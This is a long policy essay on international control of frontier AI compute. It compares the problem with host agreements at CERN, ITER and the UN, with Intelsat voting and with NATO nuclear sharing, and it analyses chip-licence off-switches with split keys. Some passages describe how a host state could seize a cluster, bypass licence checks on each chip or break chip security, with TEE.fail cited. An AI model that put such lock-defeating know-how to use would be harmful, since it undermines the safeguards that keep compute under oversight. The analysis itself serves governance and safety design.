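Some analysts think data centres already work like military bases, without any change in the law. In a section of *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) headed "Data Centers Are the New Military Bases", Kody McKinley, a veteran of US Army special operations, argues that American-backed data centres take over some of the work of bases as the United States reduces its forces in the Middle East. They do this by tying partners to American technology and keeping Chinese suppliers out. His example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, which brought an American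 board seat and pushed G42 to end its ties with Huawei. With the right safeguards, he expects this influence to be "harder to dislodge than a forward operating base".

Military bases and foreign-controlled compute sites are similar in their politics and physical risk. A drone hit the British base at Akrotiri the day after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Residents object to both kinds of site, and hosting either one shows which great power a country has chosen.

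The military-base analogy is weak on control. McKinley himself notes that the Gulf arrangements "are not treaties" and rest on contracts, audits and licence conditions. The United States can arrest and try people at Guantánamo but not in Abu Dhabi. Some of the conditions have proved easy to remove, since Washington lifted G42's licence requirement nine months after McKinley's essay appeared.

The claim that data centres are harder to remove than bases is untested, because no Gulf government has tried to expel an American operator. The threat of losing new chips may protect an operator better than a treaty protected the Americans in Niger, but the operator would have no soldiers on site to stop a seizure.

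## Internationally administered sites

China would have little reason to trust an American-run enclave, because the US government would command everyone inside it. A treaty could instead give the site to an organisation that both countries belong to, so that no single state runs it. This takes two agreements. The first, among the member states, creates the organisation and gives it the legal personality it needs to own property, hire staff and sign contracts. The second, between the organisation and its host state, sets out what each may do on the site. The land remains the host's territory, but the host promises to keep its officials out, and its courts give up most of their power over the organisation.

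The UN headquarters in New York, the particle-physics laboratory CERN near Geneva and the experimental fusion reactor ITER in southern France all depend on agreements of this kind.

### Three host agreements

| | UN headquarters | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who polices the gate | The UN decides who enters. American police guard the boundary and come inside on request. | CERN decides who enters. French and Swiss police each cover their own side of the border. | ITER controls its premises, under French rules on protection from malicious acts. |
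| Safety and labour law | American law, unless a UN regulation overrides it | CERN's own safety rules, which French and Swiss regulators monitor for radiation. Contractors who work on both sides follow one host's labour law. | French safety and environmental law. French labour inspectors may visit. |
| Electricity | In a shortage, American authorities must treat the UN like an essential US agency. | Mostly from France. The French–Swiss convention on the site has no clause on it. | The host brings up to 500 megawatts in pulses, and 120 continuously, to the site boundary. |
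| Disputes with the host | Three arbitrators | A three-member tribunal, for disputes with Switzerland | Mediation, then arbitration only if both sides agree |
| Can the host end it? | No. It lapses if the UN leaves the country. | Switzerland can, with two years' notice, if talks on changes fail. | No |

The United Nations headquarters agreement (1947) bars American officials from entering the district on duty without the Secretary-General's consent. American law still applies inside, but the UN can issue regulations that override it, and a regulation stays in force while the two sides dispute its validity. An AI site would benefit from this rule because the host could not suspend one of the site's regulations simply by disputing it.

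CERN's site crosses the French–Swiss border. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), Swiss officials need the consent of CERN's director-general to enter, and no public authority may search, requisition or expropriate its property. The Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), which the two states agreed when CERN expanded into France, applies each state's law to its own part of the site. In urgent cases, police investigating an offence on their side may make an arrest on the other, but must hand the suspect to local officers.

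CERN's machines and work crews crossed the French-Swiss border, which made it awkward to apply different laws on each side. *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007), a presentation from CERN's safety unit, described national laws as not applicable at CERN and said that CERN modelled its own safety rules on them. In 2010, France, Switzerland and CERN replaced their separate two-way agreements on radiation safety with a joint one that gives both countries' regulators a formal monitoring role, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (ASN, 2010), an announcement by the French nuclear regulator. CERN's *Towards a new approach to the labour law applicable to contractors' personnel* (2010) describes a similar change for service contractors, with each contract now following the labour law of the host state where CERN expects most of the work to take place.

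A cluster built across a border would need the same agreements. Neither host country could seize all of it, but half of a large cluster is enough for a breakout.

Both CERN texts also let the hosts protect their own security. One lets Switzerland take any useful precaution, and the 1965 convention lets each state's civil or military authorities take whatever measures they judge necessary. Such clauses seldom matter at a physics laboratory, but a host could invoke them on almost any day at a frontier AI site, so negotiators would have to limit them to defined emergencies.

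ITER's host has made the firmest commitment but also regulates the site most closely. ITER's members are Euratom (the EU's nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Their treaty, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires ITER to obey French law on safety, radiation, licensing and the environment. ITER's premises are inviolable, but a protocol allows French labour inspections there, according to ITER. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007) designates Euratom the "host party" and requires its consent for decisions on matters that the French rules cover. Any other member may withdraw after ten years, but Euratom may not.

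The ITER agreement requires the organisation to hand its facilities to France for dismantling when the experiments end. An AI treaty should not copy that clause, because the host country would end up with the chips.

### What the host can do from outside the gate

A host country can control who reaches an internationally administered site without ever entering it. The UN headquarters agreement forbids American authorities to impede delegates travelling to the headquarters, whatever the relations between the delegates' governments and the United States, and requires them to grant visas promptly. Congress has since acknowledged a duty to admit people on official UN business, in the U.S. Code's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations*. But when Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it reserved the country's right to protect its security and to control the entry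 of foreigners beyond the headquarters area. American governments have treated this as grounds for refusing visas. UN lawyers rejected that reading in the United Nations' *Status of Headquarters* (1953), papers prepared for Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. They warned that accepting it would let the United States revoke any of the UN's rights under the agreement on similar grounds.

The United States continued to refuse visas to people who had business at the UN. In November 1988 it denied one to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2014 the United States refused a visa to Iran's choice of UN ambassador, Hamid Aboutalebi, and Iran eventually appointed someone else. On 29 August 2025 the State Department announced that it was denying and revoking Palestinian officials'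 visas ahead of the General Assembly's annual meeting. This kept out the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 others. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, which he did on 25 September.

Arbitration has been of little use. In April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to arbitrate over a law ordering the PLO's office at the UN to close. The arbitration never took place, and the office stayed open because a federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not apply to it.

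The UN could work around the Arafat and Abbas visa refusals because a speech can be given in Geneva or by video. But at an AI site, technicians have to replace failed parts and inspectors have to see the machines in person, and an inspector's personal immunity is useless if the host refuses a visa. The treaty could require the host to issue multi-year visas, before the first chips arrive, to everyone on an agreed list.

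Safety law gives the host another way to stop work. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER begin the next stage of assembling its reactor, for technical reasons that included doubts about radiation shielding. There is no sign that France was using safety as a pretext. If an AI site were bound by its host's safety laws, as ITER is, the host could use an AI safety law to halt any model it considered unsafe, and other members might suspect a diplomatic motive.

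The host also controls the power lines. During the 2022 energy crisis, CERN agreed to shut down its accelerators two weeks early and run them about 20 per cent less the following year to relieve the grid. ITER's host has promised 120 megawatts of continuous power, enough for about 105,000 H100-equivalents at the Gulf projects' ratio of power to chips, but no mediator could enforce that promise in a crisis.

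### How Intelsat shared out votes

The members of an international organisation also have to decide who gives it orders. Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites, is a useful precedent because the United States was far ahead of the other members when it began. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build the network with other countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Comsat managed the system for them.

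Votes depended on expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 per cent. But newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, which would have diluted a 60.1 per cent share to slightly under 50 per cent, below that minimum, so the opening share was probably about 61 per cent.

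The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not make the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. On budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, which stopped the Europeans from blocking a decision indefinitely. In practice, members decided most questions unanimously.

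The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped American votes at 40 per cent, however much the country used the network. Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat's history shows how much a supplier can control. Europe had no rocket that could launch Symphonie, a French–German satellite, and in the 1970s the United States agreed to launch it only if its owners did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The dispute helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. American export controls on chips could have a similar effect on the members of an AI organisation. Intelsat's history is not evidence about the risk of seizure, because its satellites were in orbit, out of reach of any host's police, and each member owned its ground stations.

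### Who would own and control an international AI project

CERN is the obvious scientific model. Each member state has one vote, whatever it pays, and some decisions need the support of two-thirds of the members, such as the radiation-safety agreement that CERN (2010) put to its Council. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at nearly all useful work. A country with about three-quarters of the world's AI compute would be unlikely to accept one vote among many in such a body.

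Forethought thinks Intelsat is the better model because AGI, like satellites, would mainly have commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a plan based on this idea but warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that refrain from training frontier models, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Half the compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations.

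The United States could take ordinary decisions alone, since they need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders would together have 67 per cent, which is just enough. But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent and those shares dropped out of the count, the American share of the votes would be

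52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent

and the United States could take the major decisions alone too. Forethought's outline prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in its appendix leaves that condition out.

The plan invites China to join later. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent, it would lack the third of the votes needed to block a major decision, and it would have no site on its soil. Beijing would probably regard the project as an American bloc. In an agreement meant to limit both countries, China would want a veto equal to Washington's, as in the MIRI draft.

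ITER shows that the United States, China and Russia can belong to an organisation whose most important decisions need unanimity. Russia has remained a member since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the treaty has no clause for expelling a member. CERN, where Russia was only an observer, ended its cooperation with Moscow in November 2024. But fusion power is probably decades from commercial use, so ITER's members lose little by waiting for one another. Rivals that expected AI to decide a war would be much less willing to wait.

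### One site or several

If all frontier chips were at one international site, no member except the host could break out from its own territory. But the host's police could reach every chip, and an enemy would have a single target. One site for the world's present stock of chips would also need about 20 gigawatts, four times the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, so the members would probably need several sites.

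The table is for a project with 4.4 million H100-equivalents, as many as the Abu Dhabi campus would hold. The last column gives the estimated time the host with the most chips would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations if it seized every chip in its territory and ran them at half their top 16-bit speed.

| Where the chips are | Fewest hosts with a majority of the compute | Largest host's time to 10²⁶ operations |
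|---|---|---|
| One site | One | 13 hours |
| Half in the United States, half spread over eight others | Two: the United States and any other | 25 hours |
| Three equal sites | Two | 38 hours |
| Nine equal sites | Five | About 5 days |

In Forethought's plan, the other eight hosts together would have exactly half the compute, so no group could hold a majority without the United States. Nine equal sites would be much safer if the danger is a race in which the side with more compute wins, because five governments would have to collude to get a majority. But equal sites would do little to protect against a single dangerous model. To keep every host a year away from 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed in the table, no site could hold more than about 6,300 H100s, and the world's stock would fill about 2,700 sites. If the host trained with 8-bit numbers, the chips would run twice as fast and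 the limit per site would be halved. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations would make each run in the table ten times as long, but better algorithms would shorten it again.

The number of hosts also matters less if one country's companies run all the sites. Forethought proposes contracting the work to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The United States has nationality jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind's parent, Google, so it could give orders to the operator of a site in Germany or Japan. The treaty could require different operators at different sites, or have the organisation employ the staff itself. ITER's treaty forbids its staff to take instructions from any government.

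A powerful member could also try to replace the organisation's head. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not return. At an AI site, the director might be in charge of the computers as well as the inspectors. ITER protects its director-general better, because replacing one requires a unanimous council vote.

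### What an international owner would add

If the organisation owned the chips, a departing member would have no declared chips at home. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a state that withdraws still has its chips on its own soil. ITER's members remain liable for their share of the construction cost after they leave, which makes leaving less attractive. The organisation would run the machines, so it would know what they were computing without trusting a rival's company. Countries with few chips could get computing time and a vote, two of the things they hope to gain by building at home.

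Forethought also argues that a project far ahead of its competitors would have time to pause for a few months at a dangerous point. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as an alternative to the halt they propose, but reject it because they think nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. The members could avoid that dispute by barring the development of new models at the site and using it only to hold declared chips and run existing models.

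### Secrets, speed and defence

Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make secrets harder to protect, and the history of nuclear technology supports the worry. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded together. Colleagues asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, which he copied and Pakistan used in its bomb programme.

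Existing organisations also share too much with their members to be a template for an AI site. ITER must license its inventions to every member for fusion research, and Intelsat gave members free access to its technical data. An AI site would need to clear only a few people to handle its models and give members no automatic right to copy them. But a member that could not see the models would have to trust those few people, whose own governments might press them for copies.

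International projects can also be slow. When ITER's members signed their treaty in 2006, they expected to start operating the reactor in 2016 after spending about €5 billion on construction, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. In 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. The members supply many of the components themselves, so a late or faulty part from one country can delay the rest. Intelsat was much faster, launching its first satellite eight months after the 1964 agreements, but Comsat had ordered that satellite before anyone signed. Intelsat moved quickly because one country led it, an arrangement China would refuse.

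If a treaty had stopped everyone else from racing, slow decisions would be more dangerous than slow construction. ITER's council normally meets twice a year, and a mediator has up to 90 days to report on a dispute. A forbidden training run could start and finish in that time. The treaty would have to name an official who could stop the machines at once, and specify whether they stayed off during a dispute.

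The organisation would also have no army. American police guard the boundary of the UN headquarters, and French and Swiss police do the same at CERN, each on their own territory. This is adequate as long as the host means well. On 31 August 2025, Houthi forces, who control Yemen's capital, broke into UN premises in Sanaa, seized property and detained at least 11 staff. The UN protested and called for their release but had no force to send.

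Members could lend soldiers to guard the site, but few hosts would accept them, and a rival might see a multinational garrison as a base for whichever country commanded it. Members could instead promise sanctions or a joint military response if the host seized the site. The host might finish a training run before they agreed on either, so they would also want a way to disable the chips from outside its territory.

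## Splitting control between host and owner

If chips needed regular consent from their owner or an international body to keep running, that party could disable them from abroad after a seizure. The host would still control the building and the power, so neither side could use the facility without the other. This is called a dual-key arrangement, and NATO has the longest experience with one, through American nuclear weapons in Europe.

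### American bombs and allied aircraft

Under nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear bombs at allied air bases, and some of the host countries provide aircraft and crews to drop them in a war. NATO (2026) says the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) describes the arrangement at a Belgian base, where a US Air Force squadron guards and maintains the bombs and would hand them to the Belgian air force only on orders.

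Either side can therefore veto a joint mission. The US president can refuse to release the bombs, and the host government can refuse to let its pilots fly. The hosts have much less influence over what the United States does with its other weapons. In 1962 the United States promised only that, if there was time, it would consult its allies before a nuclear strike.

Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimate the numbers from budgets, satellite images and other public evidence. The table gives the estimates from *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

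| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American, flown in during a crisis |

Only the first four bases, which hold 40 to 60 bombs between them, have a full dual key. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 7,000 weapons in 1971 and about 100 in February 2026.

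The count of countries hosting US nuclear weapons is "five-six" because nobody outside government is sure whether Britain is one. In *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, walberque traces a delivery to that English base in July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists cites unfinished security fencing there as a reason for doubt. Britain also plans to buy at least 12 American fighters that can carry the bombs and base them at nearby RAF Marham, which may take about a decade to prepare. According to ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two countries confirmed in June 2026 that they were discussing a larger nuclear role, though Poland denied any plan to host weapons.

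### The Thor missiles and the first locks

An earlier arrangement, for Thor missiles in Britain, used physical keys. Eisenhower and British prime minister Harold Macmillan made the missile central to their talks in Bermuda in March 1957. Twigg and Scott (2000) explain that the missile was a useful way to repair relations after the Suez crisis. From August 1958 the United States sent 60 Thors to Britain. British crews operated them and Americans looked after the warheads until the last units closed in 1963, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*.

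A British officer's key began the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. doc.surf's *Nuclear sharing*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that little would have stopped the British from seizing the American key. The American veto therefore depended on Britain's good faith and on one American officer at a base full of British servicemen.

Custody was even looser elsewhere. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found that some allies could have launched American weapons on their own, especially those already loaded on aircraft kept ready for take-off. President Kennedy halted new deployments. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials wanted a lock that would prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, Kennedy ordered such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands,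 whether American or allied forces would use them.

These permissive action links are coded locks on or inside the weapon. The most modern need a code of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Their security also depends on the people who set the codes, and the early locks may have been much weaker. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the code for missiles in American silos had been eight zeros until 1977. The US Air Force has denied this.

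### Incirlik in July 2016

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016), a briefing for Congress, cites unofficial reports that Incirlik Air Base held about 50 American nuclear bombs at the time. The plotters also used the base, sending up a Turkish tanker aircraft to refuel the jets that bombed the parliament in Ankara.

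Incirlik lost mains power while American aircraft were still flying over Syria and Iraq. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), by Richard Sisk, reports that the Americans used generators to get the control tower working again. Turkey sealed off the base for several hours, let no flights leave and closed its airspace. American missions resumed on the Sunday, but mains power returned only the following Friday. In *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016), an Air Force spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the blackout had forced water rationing, though a sergeant on the base said that nothing was rationed.

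General Bekir Ercan Van, the Turkish commander of Incirlik, crossed the tarmac to ask the Americans for asylum. They refused because the base was on Turkish soil, and Turkish police arrested him. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reports the arrest of 11 other service members from the base. The police drove in several times to make arrests, but the sergeant said they never searched American buildings or questioned American personnel.

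American custody held, though nobody seems to have tried to break it. The plotters were after the government, and Erdogan's officials had no reason to want the bombs. The week still showed a limit of custody, because for some hours the Americans had the weapons but could not have flown them out without Turkey's permission. Woolf adds that moving them to another NATO country would have needed the new host's approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* later argued that by waiting so long the United States had left itself a stark choice between securing its weapons and standing by Turkey.

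Experts disagreed about how much the locks would have helped. Wesley Clark, a former NATO commander, thought a captured bomb would be as useless as "a block of concrete". Robert Peurifoy, an engineer who designed the first such controls for weapons in Europe, thought they might only delay a thief. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud," he said. Woolf's account is closer to Peurifoy's, describing the locks and vaults as a way to slow an intruder until security forces regain control.

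A week without mains power would be far worse for a data centre. A 100-megawatt site uses about 17 million kilowatt-hours a week. Generators would burn roughly 4.4 million litres of diesel to supply that, or about 150 tanker loads, and every tanker would have to pass the host's police.

If Turkey had held a key at Incirlik, the person most likely to have charge of it would have been General Van, who was arrested for siding with the coup. A treaty that gives the host a key should name the office that holds it and suspend the key if the government falls by force.

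### How a chip licence works

At a declared facility, the owner's model corresponds roughly to the bomb, and the host's site and power supply to the aircraft. The model is stored encrypted, and the owner has the decryption key. The chips could have the equivalent of the lock, which would let them run only while their licence is valid.

A chip requests a licence by generating a random number and sending it to the licensor. The licensor replies with the licence, a short digital message signed with a secret key, which contains the number and a limit on how long the chip may run or how many operations it may perform. The chip checks the signature and stops when the limit runs out. Because the random number changes each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button" that would still work after the hardware had left the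 factory.

The licensor stops the chips by declining to renew their licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since whoever has the machine can block a "stop" signal. A host that seized a site and cut the cable would only block the next licence, and the chips would stop when the current one expired.

Whoever holds the signing key governs the chips, as *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, points out. Several parties can share that power, because a secret number can be divided so that any two of three shares recover it. Suppose the secret is 7. Draw a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step:

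f(x) = 7 + 3x

The owner gets the point f(1) = 10, the host f(2) = 13 and an international body f(3) = 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore its starting value, f(0). One point reveals nothing about that value, because a line from any starting value can pass through it. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers, and they can combine the shares into a signature without assembling the whole key in one place. A two-of-two scheme has only two points, and both are needed.

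### Who can start, stop, copy and destroy

The table shows what each party could do under four ways of sharing the licence key. In all four, the host can stop the chips by cutting the power.

| Who holds shares | Who can start or continue a run | Who can stop it by refusing a licence | Who can lock the chips for good by deleting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and host, both needed | Both together | Either | Either |
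| Owner and international body, both needed | Both together | Either | Either |
| Host and international body, both needed | Both together, even against the owner's wishes | Either | Either |
| Owner, host and international body, any two needed | Any two | Any two | Any two |

If the owner and the host each hold one of the two shares, a host that seizes the site gets chips that stop working when their licences expire. The scheme does not prevent a breakout in which owner and host cooperate, and in the United States and China the two are usually on the same side.

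Under the second scheme, if the locks held, neither a seizure nor a breakout by the owner's government would succeed without the international body's signature. The host gives up little, since it keeps the power switch. But the body could stop the owner's business at any time by refusing to sign, so an owner would want written limits on when it may refuse, and a quick appeal.

The third scheme would suit chips that a company or state had already handed over to an international site. No private owner would accept it for its own machines.

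Requiring any two of the three signatures lets the facility keep running if one party loses its key share or stops responding. However, only the host keeps an individual veto. The owner and the host could together ignore the body's inspectors, and the host and the body could together run the owner's chips without the owner's consent. Negotiators could instead make the body's signature compulsory and accept either of the others as the second. That would prevent the owner and the host from bypassing the body, but the host and the body could still run the chips without the owner.

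Copying the model depends on a different key, the one that decrypts its stored files. The owner should keep this key to itself, because under a two-of-three split the host and the body could decrypt the files without the owner's consent. The exception is a joint project that trains a model at the site and keeps it nowhere else. There, requiring the owner and the body to use the key together would stop the owner from secretly taking the model home. Splitting the key does not stop a host from looking for the decrypted copy while the model runs.

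Destruction is the easiest act and needs the fewest people. The host can wreck the machines. The owner can make the model files at the site unreadable by deleting their key, and still have a copy elsewhere. If a licence key requires both of its holders, either one can also make billions of dollars' worth of chips permanently unusable, by malice or by accident. To prevent this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends encrypted backups in several places. Because each backup adds a risk of theft, the paper also suggests different keys for different batches of chips.

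Rivals may find any foreign veto unacceptable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a weaker option, in which a verifier can see the licences but cannot refuse them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes another, in which several parties must sign before a frontier training run can begin, but not for other work. The chips would then have to distinguish frontier training runs from other workloads.

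### How long a licence should last

A chip that has just received a licence can keep running after the site changes hands, until the licence expires. The next table shows how much computation a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do in that time at half its top 16-bit speed.

| Time left on the licence | Operations the cluster could perform |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 day | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 week | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
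| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection by satellite or deliver new licences on a storage device before the chips stop. That is sensible for a commercial site, but in a week this cluster could perform about thirty times the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. To enforce that ceiling through licence duration alone, licences would have to last less than six hours, and any network fault would become an emergency.

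Licences that permit only a named job would ease the problem. *Resourced Authority* describes a design in which each licence specifies a model, a budget and a period. A host that seized the site could then only continue the approved work until the licence ran out, provided that the chips could recognise a change of job.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Withholding a nuclear weapon's launch code has no effect until someone wants to launch, but AI chips are meant to run all the time, so refusing to let them run interrupts work and immediately costs the owner money. Either party to a dual key could therefore use its veto to bargain over rent, taxes or an unrelated quarrel, which would make little sense with a bomb. A veto also cannot undo what the chips have already done. Developers save partly trained models as they go, and a model stopped at 90 per cent of its planned training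 may be nearly as dangerous as the finished one.

The Americans at Incirlik could count their bombs to check that none were missing, but the owner of an AI model might never know it had been stolen, because copying it leaves the original in place. The thief can also run the copy on other chips in another country, where no licence applies.

The hardest problem is how long the locks must hold. The locks at Incirlik had to last only until soldiers arrived, and about 130 people guarded the vaults. At a neutral or internationally run site, probably no soldiers would come, so the locks might have to resist a government's best engineers for as long as the chips were worth using, which may be years. With 100,000 chips, the engineers could also ruin a thousand while learning to open one and still have 99,000 left.

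The engineers might not be able to use what they learned to unlock the rest of the chips immediately. A chip checks a licence with the public half of the signing key, so opening it does not reveal the secret half, and the engineers would have to make each chip skip the check. If a software flaw allowed that, they could unlock the whole cluster in an afternoon. If each chip needed an hour of a technician's work, 500 technicians on eight-hour shifts would need 25 days for 100,000 chips. That is about as long as the cluster would then need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

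### How mature the locks are

Locks this strong are still mostly designs in 2026. *Resourced Authority*, published that August, treats chip licences as one part of a proposed system.

Part of the difficulty is that, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most companies that design AI chips appear to go against important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break the product. The same paper warns that a flaw in the security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Nvidia already sells chips that can keep a customer's data hidden from the company running the server, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. In October 2025 academic researchers supported that doubt with an attack called TEE.fail. Using a device that cost less than $1,000, they read a server's memory traffic and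 extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, which also let them get round the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack needs physical access, which a host has by definition.

Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about the tamper-proof processor they describe. In November 2024 they thought developers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to chips already in use. The processor would still have to withstand years of attacks before a rival government trusted it.

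Until then, the parties could build an arrangement like Thor's, in which an officer from each side must turn a key to connect the power or the network. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access for inspectors can often substitute for the missing technology. This arrangement would reveal a seizure immediately, but the foreign keyholder, like the American officer at a Thor base, could not prevent one.

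### The charge that sharing spreads weapons

Critics argue that nuclear sharing spreads the weapons it is meant to contain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars states with nuclear weapons from handing them, or control over them, to anyone else. Ivanova (2023) accepts that American custody is lawful in peacetime but points out that in a war the president can release the bombs to foreign governments. Russia has repeatedly accused NATO of breaking the treaty, while also claiming to have placed its own warheads in Belarus. *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (China Military Online, 2026), a commentary, argues that bringing more European countries into the arrangement raises the risk of nuclear conflict.

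NATO replies that the treaty's negotiators took sharing into account, and the history supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the relevant articles together in the 1960s to leave existing NATO arrangements alone while denying West Germany control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted because the United States promised never to give up its veto.

Defenders also credit sharing with keeping allies from building their own bombs. France, Italy and West Germany agreed in 1957 to work together on nuclear weapons, but Charles de Gaulle ended the project the following year. None of today's hosts on the continent has built a bomb. But American pressure, the cost and the treaty also held them back, so it is hard to say how much sharing contributed.

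The objection is stronger for compute in one respect. Guarding a locked bomb teaches the host little about making one, whereas local staff at a frontier cluster learn to run it, and a leaked model gives the host the finished product. The reply is stronger too, because a shared cluster is useful every day, so a government that receives computing time from it has less need for a secret cluster of its own.

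Splitting control works only while the host government trusts the other keyholder. South Korea hosted American nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1991, but in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, it began a secret nuclear weapons programme of its own. It gave up the programme under American pressure. A host that feared losing its licences would have a similar reason to collect chips without locks. Washington changed its terms for the Emirates twice in 2026.

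## Rival states hosting each other's compute

Under cross-hosting, the United States would keep some of its chips in China, China would keep some of its chips in the United States, and each would use its own remotely. Each site would be protected by the host's fear of losing its own chips abroad, instead of by locks on the chips. If China took over the American chips on its soil, the United States could take over the Chinese ones. The same threat might discourage cheating at home, since a state that began a forbidden training run on its own soil would risk the chips it had placed abroad.

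Nobody appears to have published an outright proposal for the United States and China to host each other's frontier compute, so the idea is largely untested, though the reasoning behind it is much older than AI.

### Hostages as a substitute for trust

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) noted that ancient rulers exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show that it wasn't poisoned, and even deliberately exchanged spies. These customs suited people who distrusted each other and had no court to enforce their promises. Schelling argued that the nuclear "balance of terror" was a modern exchange of hostages, in which each superpower held the other's population within reach of its missiles while the people stayed at home. He also imagined more literal versions, such as sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, or moving both governments to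 one island, where they would occupy alternate blocks of its city.

According to Schelling, a hostage has to matter to the giver, and the holder has to know that it does. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. The giver must also expect the holder to leave the hostage unharmed as long as the giver keeps to the agreement. Chips meet the first condition fairly well because they have a market price, though an agreement would have to stop either side from sending its oldest ones.

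Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea to business. In his model, a supplier buys specialised equipment to serve one customer and loses money if the customer cancels. The supplier will accept a lower price if the customer posts a hostage that it forfeits by cancelling. If the hostage is worth as much as the specialised investment, and the supplier receives the hostage's full value after a cancellation, the contract works as well as a merger of the two firms.

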